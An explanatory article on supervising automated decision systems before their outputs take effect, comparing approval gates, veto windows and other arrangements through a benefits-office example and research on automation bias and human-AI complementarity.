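# Supervising the outputs of automated decision systems before they take effect

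## What it means to supervise an output before it takes effect

An automated decision system is software that takes in records about a case and produces an output an organisation can act on, such as a score, a flag, a recommendation, a drafted letter or a command to another computer. Benefits agencies use such systems to find overpayments, hospitals to read scans, and employers to sort job applications. Supervising an output before it takes effect means giving a person the chance to examine it, and to change or stop it, before it affects anyone.

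Much regulation relies on the chance to review an output before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and companies promise that a person checks every output before a customer sees it. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) treats all of these as versions of one premise, that the human stays in control. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says the "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. The phrase covers very different jobs, from a caseworker who works through a claim with the software's help to a clerk with a stop button.

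Four terms help distinguish such jobs. An *output* is whatever the system produces about a case. Its *effect* is the resulting change in the world, such as a stopped payment or a deleted file. The *target* is the person or organisation the output concerns, and the *reviewer* is the person who examines the output and can change or stop it. For example, a score of 0.83 in a database can cost the target a month's rent, but only once someone has connected it to the payment software.

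### From score to stopped payment

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that flags 10,000 claimants a month as overpaid, and one in ten of those flags is wrong. One woman is wrongly flagged because her employer filed the same month's wages twice.

The system begins by pulling her wage records. A clerk could check at this point that the records are current and belong to her. The system then computes a score that estimates how likely an overpayment is, and flags any case that scores above a threshold. Nobody looks at her case at this step, but the threshold someone chose determines how many people like her end up in the queue. A reviewer could now open the flag, read the file and call the employer. If the flag remains, the system drafts a decision with a sum to repay, which a caseworker could sign, amend or hold back. The office could also write to her and wait two weeks so that she can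 point out the double filing. Finally, the system sends a command to the payment software, and a supervisor could still take her name off the list before the monthly run, which would leave her with no money.

The errors a person can catch depend on where in the process they check. The clerk at the start sees two identical wage entries, while the supervisor at the end sees only a list of names and amounts. The office must also decide what happens when nobody acts. Under an approval gate, the recipient's payment continues until a person approves stopping it. Under a veto window, the payment stops unless a person intervenes in time.

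*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traces a similar chain for Avola, a real tool that supports benefits caseworkers. According to the public algorithm register, the caseworker has the final say. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a check against government records fails because the data are out of date, the caseworker does not notice, and an eligible person loses the benefit. The paper attributes the missed error to the organisation's trust in legal automation as error-free and objective, rather than to one careless employee.

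### Appeal and audit come later

A claimant who has lost her payment can appeal, and an auditor can review closed cases, but in both cases a person checks the decision only after it has taken effect. An appeal may restore the money, but the claimant will still have gone weeks without it, and she has to notice the decision, understand it and object. An audit covers many cases at once and can expose a pattern that a reviewer working file by file could easily miss, for example that double wage filings account for a third of the wrong flags.

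*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that divides this work into layers. Real-time oversight halts or changes single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An office needs more than the real-time layer because its reviewers can spend years helping people affected by the double filing while nobody repairs the data feed.

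The law does not always distinguish between review before a decision takes effect and review afterward. European data-protection law gives people a right to obtain human intervention in an automated decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* interprets this as review after the fact, with no guidance on how to judge its quality. That differs from having a person review the output before it takes effect.

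Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS that relied on the people it flagged to correct its errors. It sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No employee took part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these determinations wrong, against 44% where a human reviewer had been present. The two sets of cases may have differed to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers contributed, and a 44% error rate is itself dreadful. When the state settled a class-action lawsuit in February 2017, it agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. By that August it had reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million.

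### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to do. They list nine possible roles, including slowing a process down, standing by for emergencies and preserving jobs. Laux (2024) sorts the usual rationales into two groups, one covering performance and safety and the other covering values such as legitimacy, accountability and dignity. For the benefits office, the aims that matter most are correcting errors, keeping a human judgement in the decision, and giving someone responsibility for it.

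Correction covers several kinds of error. The system may have a fact wrong, as with the double filing. It may have the facts right but miss the circumstances, such as that the extra income was compensation, which the rules disregard. Or its flags may be accurate on average but fall on one group for reasons the office would not defend. Human judgement is a separate purpose. Many people hold that a decision of this weight should come from somebody who has considered the claimant as a person and can give her reasons for it, whether or not the answer changes. Responsibility means that somebody answers for the decision afterwards.

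An arrangement can serve one of these aims without serving another. If a caseworker signs 400 letters a day, every decision has a person's name on it, but hardly any are reviewed. A second program that searches for duplicate wage filings might correct more errors than the caseworker does, without adding any human judgement. A long interview with each claimant would add that judgement but might not reduce the number of errors.

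Part of the explanation is what the person's answer can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from computability theory to distinguish "trivial monitoring", where the human can only let the machine proceed or halt it, from "endpoint action", where the human supplies the last step, and "involved interaction", where machine and human pass the work back and forth. In the benefits office, a stop button is enough to protect a claimant who owes nothing, but it can't correct a letter demanding €800 from someone who owes €80. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the more often a person's answers steer the process, the easier it is to explain the result but the harder it is to say who is responsible for it.

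Responsibility can also fall on someone who had no real power to prevent the harm. Elish, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it, and showed which station had control in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed the mistake. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. The charge met the aim of having someone answer for the accident, but only formally.

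### Three levels of effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate work by people assigned to monitor a system and intervene when its risks warrant it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they set out three increasingly demanding levels.

*Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the software cannot match a claimant to her records, a caseworker works out the entitlement by hand. *Error detection* is harder because the system is running normally, with no indication of which outputs are wrong. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this reviewer can recognise them, and whether the available remedy works. *Synergy* means that the reviewer intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, with few enough mistakes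 of their own that person and system together do better than either would separately.

A team can be good at handover but poor at detection. Caseworkers who calculate a claim perfectly when the software can't process it may still approve the double filing, because nothing prompted them to look for it.

Synergy has been hard to achieve in recent tests. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), simply combining human and AI judgements gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two could have added no more than 8.9 points. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets. They saw considerable room for improvement, but the methods they tried for combining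 judgements improved little, on average, on the better of the two sources. People given AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. These were safety-relevant test items, and a caseworker who can telephone an employer may have more to contribute than a rater with a fixed item on a screen.

### Automation bias

The fall in corrections that Shi and colleagues measured fits automation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Skitka calls these mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer who confirms the flag with both identical wage entries open on the screen commits an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks a wrong repayment sum because the software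 highlighted only the employment dates commits an error of omission, as does an office that never examines unflagged claims.

In Skitka's experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but their gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so an office that looked only at total accuracy would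 have missed the problem.

Students using a joystick differ from caseworkers, but automation bias does not seem limited to beginners. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found it in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that it persists when people are assisted by current AI. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable awareness of it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. If the 2010 review is right that instructions do not prevent automation bias, awareness alone will not reduce it much.

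### The cases that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where a computer runs normal operations and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they cannot automate, including handling abnormal situations. Operators then stop doing the routine work that maintained their skills. Manual control deteriorates without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who takes over is therefore out of practice when the plant is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. The first people to monitor such plants could rely on skills they had learned as manual operators, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills.

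Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Monitoring also poses a logical problem. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but then asks the operator to check those decisions. An operator who cannot weigh as many factors as quickly as the computer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

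About one in ten of the flags that reviewers at the benefits office see is wrong, so they are not watching an uneventful display. The logical difficulty is smaller when a reviewer knows something the system does not, such as what the employer says on the telephone, but it remains in full when both have only the same database. Loss of practice applies most directly. The World Economic Forum made the same point about AI in 2026, that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising work the system now does for them. A caseworker who spent years calculating entitlements by hand will probably recognise a double filing, but a colleague who has only handled flags may not. If the software settles the easy claims, that colleague also has to start with the difficult ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which could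 reduce the savings the office bought its system to make.

### The basic sum

Whether reviewers reduce the number of errors depends on their catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and their false override rate, which is the share of right outputs they change. For illustration, suppose reviewers examine all 10,000 flags with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 5%.

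| | Flags | Reviewers change | Reviewers let stand | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Right flags | 9,000 | 450 | 8,550 | 450 |
| All flags | 10,000 | 950 | 9,050 | 950 |

Reviewing 10,000 files a month reduces the office's errors from 1,000 to 950. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is 9.5%. Almost half of those changes are mistakes, but a manager who knows that about 10% of flags are wrong might find the rate reassuring.

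In general, with *W* wrong outputs, *R* right ones, a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, there are (1 − *c*)*W* + *fR* errors after review. Review lowers the count only if *cW* is greater than *fR*, which here requires a false override rate below about 5.6%. This limit falls as the system improves. If only 2% of the flags were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 100 errors and introduce 490, raising the total from 200 to 590.

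A plain count gives all errors equal weight, and the office probably should not. The 500 wrong flags that survive review take money from people who are entitled to it, while the 450 false overrides let real overpayments continue. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment does five times the harm of a missed overpayment. Review then cuts the monthly harm from 5,000 units to 2,950, which is a strong case for keeping the reviewers. With the better system, which is wrong 2% of the time, review cuts the harm only from 1,000 units to 990.

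## Choosing how far an output may go without a person

With ten thousand files to read each month, reviewers fall behind, and some flags will still be unopened on the day of the payment run. The office has to decide in advance what happens to those flags, and that decision can matter more than how well reviewers handle the files they do open.

### Five arrangements for one flag

In the case of the woman whose employer filed her wages twice, the office can let the output *act at once*. The system flags her on Tuesday night and sends the command to the payment software in the same minute. Her money doesn't arrive on Friday, and the first person to consider her case is whoever answers when she calls.

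Under a *veto window*, the system holds the command for, say, ten working days, during which a reviewer can cancel it. If a reviewer opens her file on the fourth day, sees the two identical entries and cancels the command, her payment continues and she may never hear about it. If the reviewer is off sick and nobody steps in, the payment stops on the tenth day.

Under an *approval gate*, the command waits until a caseworker approves it. If nobody does, the wrongly flagged claimant keeps her money. The people in the queue who were overpaid also keep theirs, and their debts grow by another month. There are about nine of them for every wrongly flagged claimant.

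The output can also be a *recommendation* to a caseworker, who has to decide the case rather than release a decision the system has drafted. The caseworker can lower the sum, ask for payslips or close the file, and the payment continues until they decide. Calling the output a recommendation doesn't settle its legal status, though. In the SCHUFA case, cited in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

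Finally, the output can be only a *signal*. A mark appears beside her name the next time a caseworker opens her file, or the office sends the information to her. No response is required, so if nobody acts on the mark, it can stay there for years without any queue showing it as overdue.

### Flags that nobody reaches

Suppose reviewers check 6,000 of the 10,000 flags before the payment run. As before, they catch half of the wrong flags they see and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. The last two columns of the table show the errors weighted by harm, with a wrongly stopped payment counted first as five times as harmful as an overpayment that continues, then as twenty times as harmful.

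| Arrangement | Payments wrongly stopped | Overpayments that continue | Harm at 5 to 1 | Harm at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Veto window | 700 | 270 | 3,770 | 14,270 |
| Approval gate | 300 | 3,870 | 5,370 | 9,870 |

The reviewers do identical work under the veto window and the approval gate, so the two differ only in what happens to the 4,000 flags the reviewers never open, 400 of which are wrong. At 5 to 1, the veto window does less harm than the approval gate, which does slightly more harm than having no reviewers. At 20 to 1, the approval gate is clearly the best of the three.

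Let *p* be the share of wrong outputs among those no reviewer reaches, *s* the harm when a wrong output takes effect, and *d* the harm of holding up a right one. Letting unreviewed outputs take effect does less harm than holding them if *ps* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*d*. If one flag in ten is wrong, *s* must be less than nine times *d*. If only 2% of flags are wrong, the limit rises to 49 times *d*.

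Delaying action on a correct flag may do less harm than it seems, because the flag will still be in the queue next month and the office can still recover the money. If the office wrongly stops a payment, the harm includes any bills the claimant couldn't pay in the meantime. An office that chooses a default is judging how large one harm is relative to the other, even if nobody records that judgment.

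### Why approval and veto differ in kind

Engineers have long ranked such arrangements by how much authority the machine holds. In their influential model of levels of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rate each function of a system separately. The benefits office could let the software collect wage records on its own and still give it hardly any authority over payments. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. A recommendation or a signal belongs below level 5, and an output that takes effect at once belongs above level 6.

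On this scale, moving from level 5 to level 6 is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it also changes whether the process needs a person to produce a decision. A process with an approval gate produces no decisions if the caseworker is removed. The caseworker is therefore a necessary part of the cause of every decision, which is how Baum and Laux define a human in the loop. A process with a veto window runs by default and keeps producing decisions without the reviewer, who is on the loop and can only correct it. A reviewer who cancels a stop does become necessary to that one result, while the approving caseworker is necessary to every result.

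On this definition, a person can be necessary without being useful. A mandatory signature counts as a gate however routine it has become, so a clerk who signs 400 letters a day is fully in the loop. Baum and Laux say that a person in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to make that position effective.

When caseworkers at an approval gate stop working, the queue grows and somebody complains. But if reviewers in a veto window stop working, the system still stops payments on schedule, and the record looks the same as if the reviewers had read everything and found nothing wrong. An office that chooses a veto window therefore needs separate proof that somebody reviewed the decisions.

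The choice also depends on which law the office is trying to satisfy. European data-protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux report that many people read this as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux classify the oversight that the AI Act requires as corrective. Adding a person's signature might satisfy the data-protection rule on that reading, but it would do little to meet a duty to notice errors and intervene.

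Two people in the same causal position can reach their judgements differently. One caseworker works out the entitlement from the file and then compares it with the system's figure. Another sees only the entries that the software has highlighted. Baum and Laux call the first relationship complementary and the second hybrid, because the system's representation of the case is part of the second caseworker's judgement. Only the first caseworker provides an independent check, although both may sign the same form.

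### Correcting in real time, afterwards or beforehand

A person on the loop can correct the system at three times. In the benefits office, a reviewer corrects it in real time by cancelling the stop on the woman's payment before Friday's payment run. A team leader corrects it afterwards by reading last month's closed cases and having the duplicate wage filings filtered out. A director corrects it beforehand by ruling that it may never withhold more than a tenth of anyone's payment.

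Baum and Laux class a review as real-time correction if the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect. This includes a batch review for which the office holds all its decisions for two weeks. A review the morning after the payment run is correction afterwards, and changes only what happens to later claimants.

Limits set beforehand apply to whole classes of decisions. The director has to judge whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, since nobody at that level will see individual cases. Baum and Laux add that the director must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Limits that nobody can revisit are just part of the system's design. Baum and Laux expect this form of control to remain workable for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, when the agents act too fast and in too many places for anyone to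 review each action.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts roughly 96% of them. In 2018 it described its plans for software that could approve simple claims but never decline one. The software would pass a claim to staff if information was missing, if it couldn't categorise the accident, or if the claim scored as both uncertain and complex. An error by the software could cost the corporation money, but couldn't by itself cause an injured person's claim to be declined.

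The benefits office could copy this by letting its system clear flags and raise payments that are too low on its own, while requiring a caseworker to review every reduction before it takes effect. The drawback is that staff would see only the hard or adverse cases, which is the division of labour Bainbridge warned about.

### What a person's answer can change

Whether the process needs a person's answer is a separate question from what that answer can change. Chiodo and colleagues describe three classes of human involvement, from monitoring to full interaction, and illustrate them with a route planner. Under *trivial monitoring*, the planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject. Under *endpoint action*, it offers several and the driver picks one. Under *involved interaction*, the driver shapes the search throughout, including the time of travel and the number of stops.

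In the benefits office, trivial monitoring lets a caseworker block the repayment demand or let it go out. Endpoint action lets the caseworker set the final sum. With involved interaction, the caseworker can discard the duplicate filing and then mark part of the income as compensation, having the system recalculate after each change.

Chiodo and colleagues separate the classes by testing each question the person has to answer. A question is real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option to halt the machine doesn't count. A form with twenty fields for the caseworker's observations would be trivial monitoring if the software issued a demand for the same sum whatever the caseworker typed. Anyone judging an arrangement can try this by changing an answer and running the case again. A changed output shows that the answer can matter, but an unchanged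 one doesn't show that it can't, since some other answer might have made a difference. Neither result settles how much say the person has overall. Chiodo and colleagues consider it hard to show that a person does something meaningful, and that the setup isn't a facade for an arrangement with less human involvement.

Formally equivalent options can also differ greatly in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are in principle the same as one choice from a list of every combination of answers, but that list would have more than a million entries, too many for anyone to use.

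The formal classes don't match the distinction between approval and veto. A caseworker who must say yes or no to each stopped payment is in the loop according to Baum and Laux, since nothing happens without an answer. Chiodo and colleagues would call the same job trivial monitoring. Both descriptions are right, and the office needs both. An approval gate protects claimants whose cases nobody gets to, but if it accepts only yes or no, the caseworker can't correct a letter that demands the wrong sum.

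Giving a reviewer more ways to respond isn't always better. Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone who has to correct an output must be as capable as the machine at the original task, while someone who can abort it only needs to recognise that something is wrong. Where errors are easy to spot and hard to repair, a stop button may be all a reviewer can use well. But they also expect reviewers in this passive role to be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to halt a process.

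### What should decide the choice

Reversibility is the first consideration, because it determines how much harm a missed error does. A wrongly stopped payment does little damage if the office restores it the next morning, but a great deal if the claimant has already lost her flat. An effect is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the error, has the power to undo it and can also repair the consequences. Sometimes the office can limit the effect instead of adding a person to check the output. For example, recovering a supposed debt at €10 a month would leave time to find most errors before they hurt anyone.

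Some outputs take effect too quickly for a person to intervene. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes (in the loop), chooses a route that the driver can override (on the loop), and brakes by itself in an emergency. Emergency braking is over before the driver could correct it, so the only way to control it is to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within legal limits.

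A collision warning is a signal, in terms of the five arrangements, because it leaves the braking to the driver. It prevents a crash only if the driver notices it, understands it and brakes hard enough in the time that remains. Automatic braking doesn't wait for the driver, but a false alarm then stops the car instead of just startling the driver. A fair comparison has to count crashes over the same distance in similar cars, including any caused by needless braking. Sensor accuracy alone can't settle the choice, because a correct warning can still come too late. The benefits office, by contrast, pays monthly and has weeks to check its flags, so lack of time is no reason to let them take effect immediately.

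The harm caused by delay is separate from the time available to act. A hospital may have an hour to respond to a scan even though every minute of delay does harm, while an overpayment can wait a month with little harm. When waiting is harmful and errors are hard to reverse, the office can sometimes take a small interim step, such as pausing a planned increase but leaving the current payment alone, until a caseworker has reviewed the case.

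The choice also depends on whether a person judges such cases better than the system does. In the late 2010s a growing number of human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, somewhat reluctantly concluded that a system should take over a high-stakes decision only if it is significantly better than people. Their reasoning starts from automation bias, in which people watch a poor system closely but relax when a system is nearly always right. The danger is therefore greatest when a system is reliable enough for people to trust but still makes errors that matter. At some very high level of reliability, reviewers are just as inattentive, but this hardly matters because so few errors remain, as with an automatic gearbox.

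The arithmetic of review supports this conclusion for very accurate systems, because as a system improves, reviewers can wrongly override fewer of its correct flags before they add more errors than they remove. If 0.2% of flags are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, they reduce errors overall only if they wrongly override less than about 0.1% of the correct flags.

But a system that outperforms people can still make many mistakes. Software that is right 75% of the time beats experts who are right 60% of the time, yet it gets one case in four wrong. The experts may be right in many of those cases, but their review helps only if someone can tell which cases those are. In the recent tests of human-AI complementarity described earlier, people could have improved somewhat on the AI, but the methods for combining their judgements achieved little of that improvement. This favours removing the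 human check where the reviewer and the system work from the same information. The argument is weaker where the reviewer can find out more, such as when a caseworker can ring the employer.

An average can also hide the cases that most need a person. The benefits system might outperform caseworkers over all 10,000 flags but get nearly every double filing wrong. The office should compare the two for each kind of case and withdraw its reviewers only where the system is more accurate. Even there, it may still need reviewers if it wants to keep a human judgement in the decision as well as correct errors.

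### Why incident counts do not give failure rates

Collections of AI incidents look like an obvious place to find out which arrangement fails most often. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, assembled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to the financial filings of the companies involved. Their coding rules, which borrow four levels from an OECD framework, ask who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed:

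| Level | How the harmful act took effect |
|---|---|
| Out of the loop | No person reviewed it or could stop it |
| On the loop | The system acted while a person monitored it and could intervene |
| In the loop | A person approved or carried out the output, case by case |
| Human support | A person acted, with the system as a tool |

Under these rules, the harmed person never counts as the human in the loop, so the questionnaires that Michigan's unemployment agency sent to the people it accused would not have counted. Automatically suspending every case above a threshold counts as out of the loop. The in-the-loop level covers alerts and scores that a person acted on as well as drafts that a person approved, so it groups approval gates with recommendations and signals.

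The paper gives no totals for the four levels, although the accompanying dataset has a field for them. Calculating failure rates would also require the number of outputs that passed through each arrangement, including those that caused no trouble. Suppose 300 incidents involved approval gates and 600 involved systems acting alone. If organisations used gates for only a tenth as many decisions as they left to systems acting alone, the gates would have five times the failure rate.

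The counted incidents are also unrepresentative. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. Their 1,901 cases all involve a company that files with the US securities regulator, so a benefits agency that built its own software would not appear among them. An error that a reviewer corrects is unlikely to make the news, so the count omits most successes of human review.

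*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, shows how badly the selection of incidents can distort a comparison between approval gates and full autonomy. In its main set of records, the harmful outcome actually occurred in 32 of 59 cases (54%) involving fully autonomous agents and in only 2 of 25 cases (8%) involving approval gates. This gap is weak evidence for approval because the two groups have different mixes of sources. Researchers who had reported a weakness or staged a demonstration supplied 23 of the 25 approval-gated records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones, and such records almost never involve a harmful outcome, whatever the arrangement.

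In a separate calculation on the full catalogue that gives every arrangement the same mix of sources, the share with a harmful outcome is 41% for approval-gated agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. Even these figures are not enough to rank the arrangements, because the main set contains only two approval-gated records from real use or safety failures.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses incident records more modestly. Its two coders sorted 695 incidents into low and high autonomy but drew no inference from the difference in size between the groups. For each type of failure, they compared what the people involved in each group could still understand, observe, control or repair when things went wrong. An office can use incident records in the same way, comparing its own plans with descriptions of how arrangements break down.

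## How many wrong outputs reviewers catch

The benefits office calculation assumed that reviewers correct half of the wrong flags and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. Few studies of real reviewers report either rate. Researchers more often compare the accuracy of people helped by a system with that of people alone or the system alone. That comparison shows whether review helps overall, but not how many errors the reviewers caught. Readers can sometimes work out that number by subtraction.

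### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision, much as a caseworker does with a recommendation.

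Hedges' *g* puts results from different tasks on one scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures these experiments used, an organisation would on average have done better to let the stronger party work alone. Where the law rules that out, the gain over people alone matters more.

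The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, had a positive average of 0.19, but there were too few results to rule out zero. Confirming or cancelling a flag is a decision task, as were the tasks behind about 85% of the results in the review.

It mattered even more who was better at the task to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone beat people, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One team whose work the review covers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks, two of which came out in opposite directions:

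| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of every 100 birds, the AI got 27 wrong and the people working with it got only 10 wrong. They must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors, a catch rate of 63% or more. The AI also got 27 of every 100 hotel reviews wrong, but the people working with it got 31 wrong, so they changed four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. If they corrected a third of the AI's errors, for example, they must also have changed 13 of its 73 right answers.

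Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. This fits Bainbridge's objection to having people check a computer that outperforms them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer systems might have changed the result. But a much larger synthesis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, has since found the loss again. It covered only generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the two reviews overlap, so the larger loss in the newer one doesn't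 establish that the problem has grown.

The comparison with the better of the two uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent, built on another company's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30 papers, but the researchers warn that models from different families can make similar mistakes. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average can predict the result in a particular office.

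Across the experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work than when both made the whole decision. The 2024 review had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to show whether it helped. The 2026 association is firmer but still exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Reviewers who know only what the system knows

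A reviewer who has exactly the same facts as the system can improve on it only by weighing those facts better. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested how well people do this. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's favourite subject and the family's socio-economic status.

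For each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to take estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova matched the two sets of estimates to within two percentiles and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other, acting as the human in the loop, could adjust them first.

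Participants chose the model about 73% of the time when they could change its answer, compared with 66% when they had to accept it. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted when they could make changes. But those predictions were slightly worse, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the model's unadjusted estimates.

The participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, but they didn't focus on the least accurate ones. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of the estimates, those off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they adjusted an estimate, they moved large errors by less than the others (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

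Participants had little chance of succeeding at the task. The model had already used all nine facts, so a large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than students with that profile typically do, for reasons the profile didn't include. Studying the profile for longer would not have revealed those reasons. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to second-guess a forecast using the same data, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can consult other information. The loss was also small, at 0.6 percentiles.

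Biased advice is a different problem, because a reviewer can know about the bias without knowing more about the case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the summer of 2023, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

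The applicants were real people who had done two tasks for the researchers some months earlier. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of play money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The researchers based each professional's pay on the chosen applicant's results, using the sums for "hiring" decisions and the repayment for "lending" decisions, so the professionals had a reason to choose well.

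Gaudeul and colleagues had a third of the professionals decide alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers explicitly warned the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its model as often as the second group followed the fair one.

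They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice. Instead, they earned no more than the group that had no model.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair model no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias remained. Those advised by the generic model favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups, so the generic model's bias added to their own.

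The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but its payment scheme rewarded professionals for ignoring the warning about discrimination, because the generic model was the more accurate predictor of how applicants would perform. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether they had been right. An office that wants its reviewers to correct bias has to tell them that this is part of their job, and probably has to stop rewarding them for leaving bias uncorrected.

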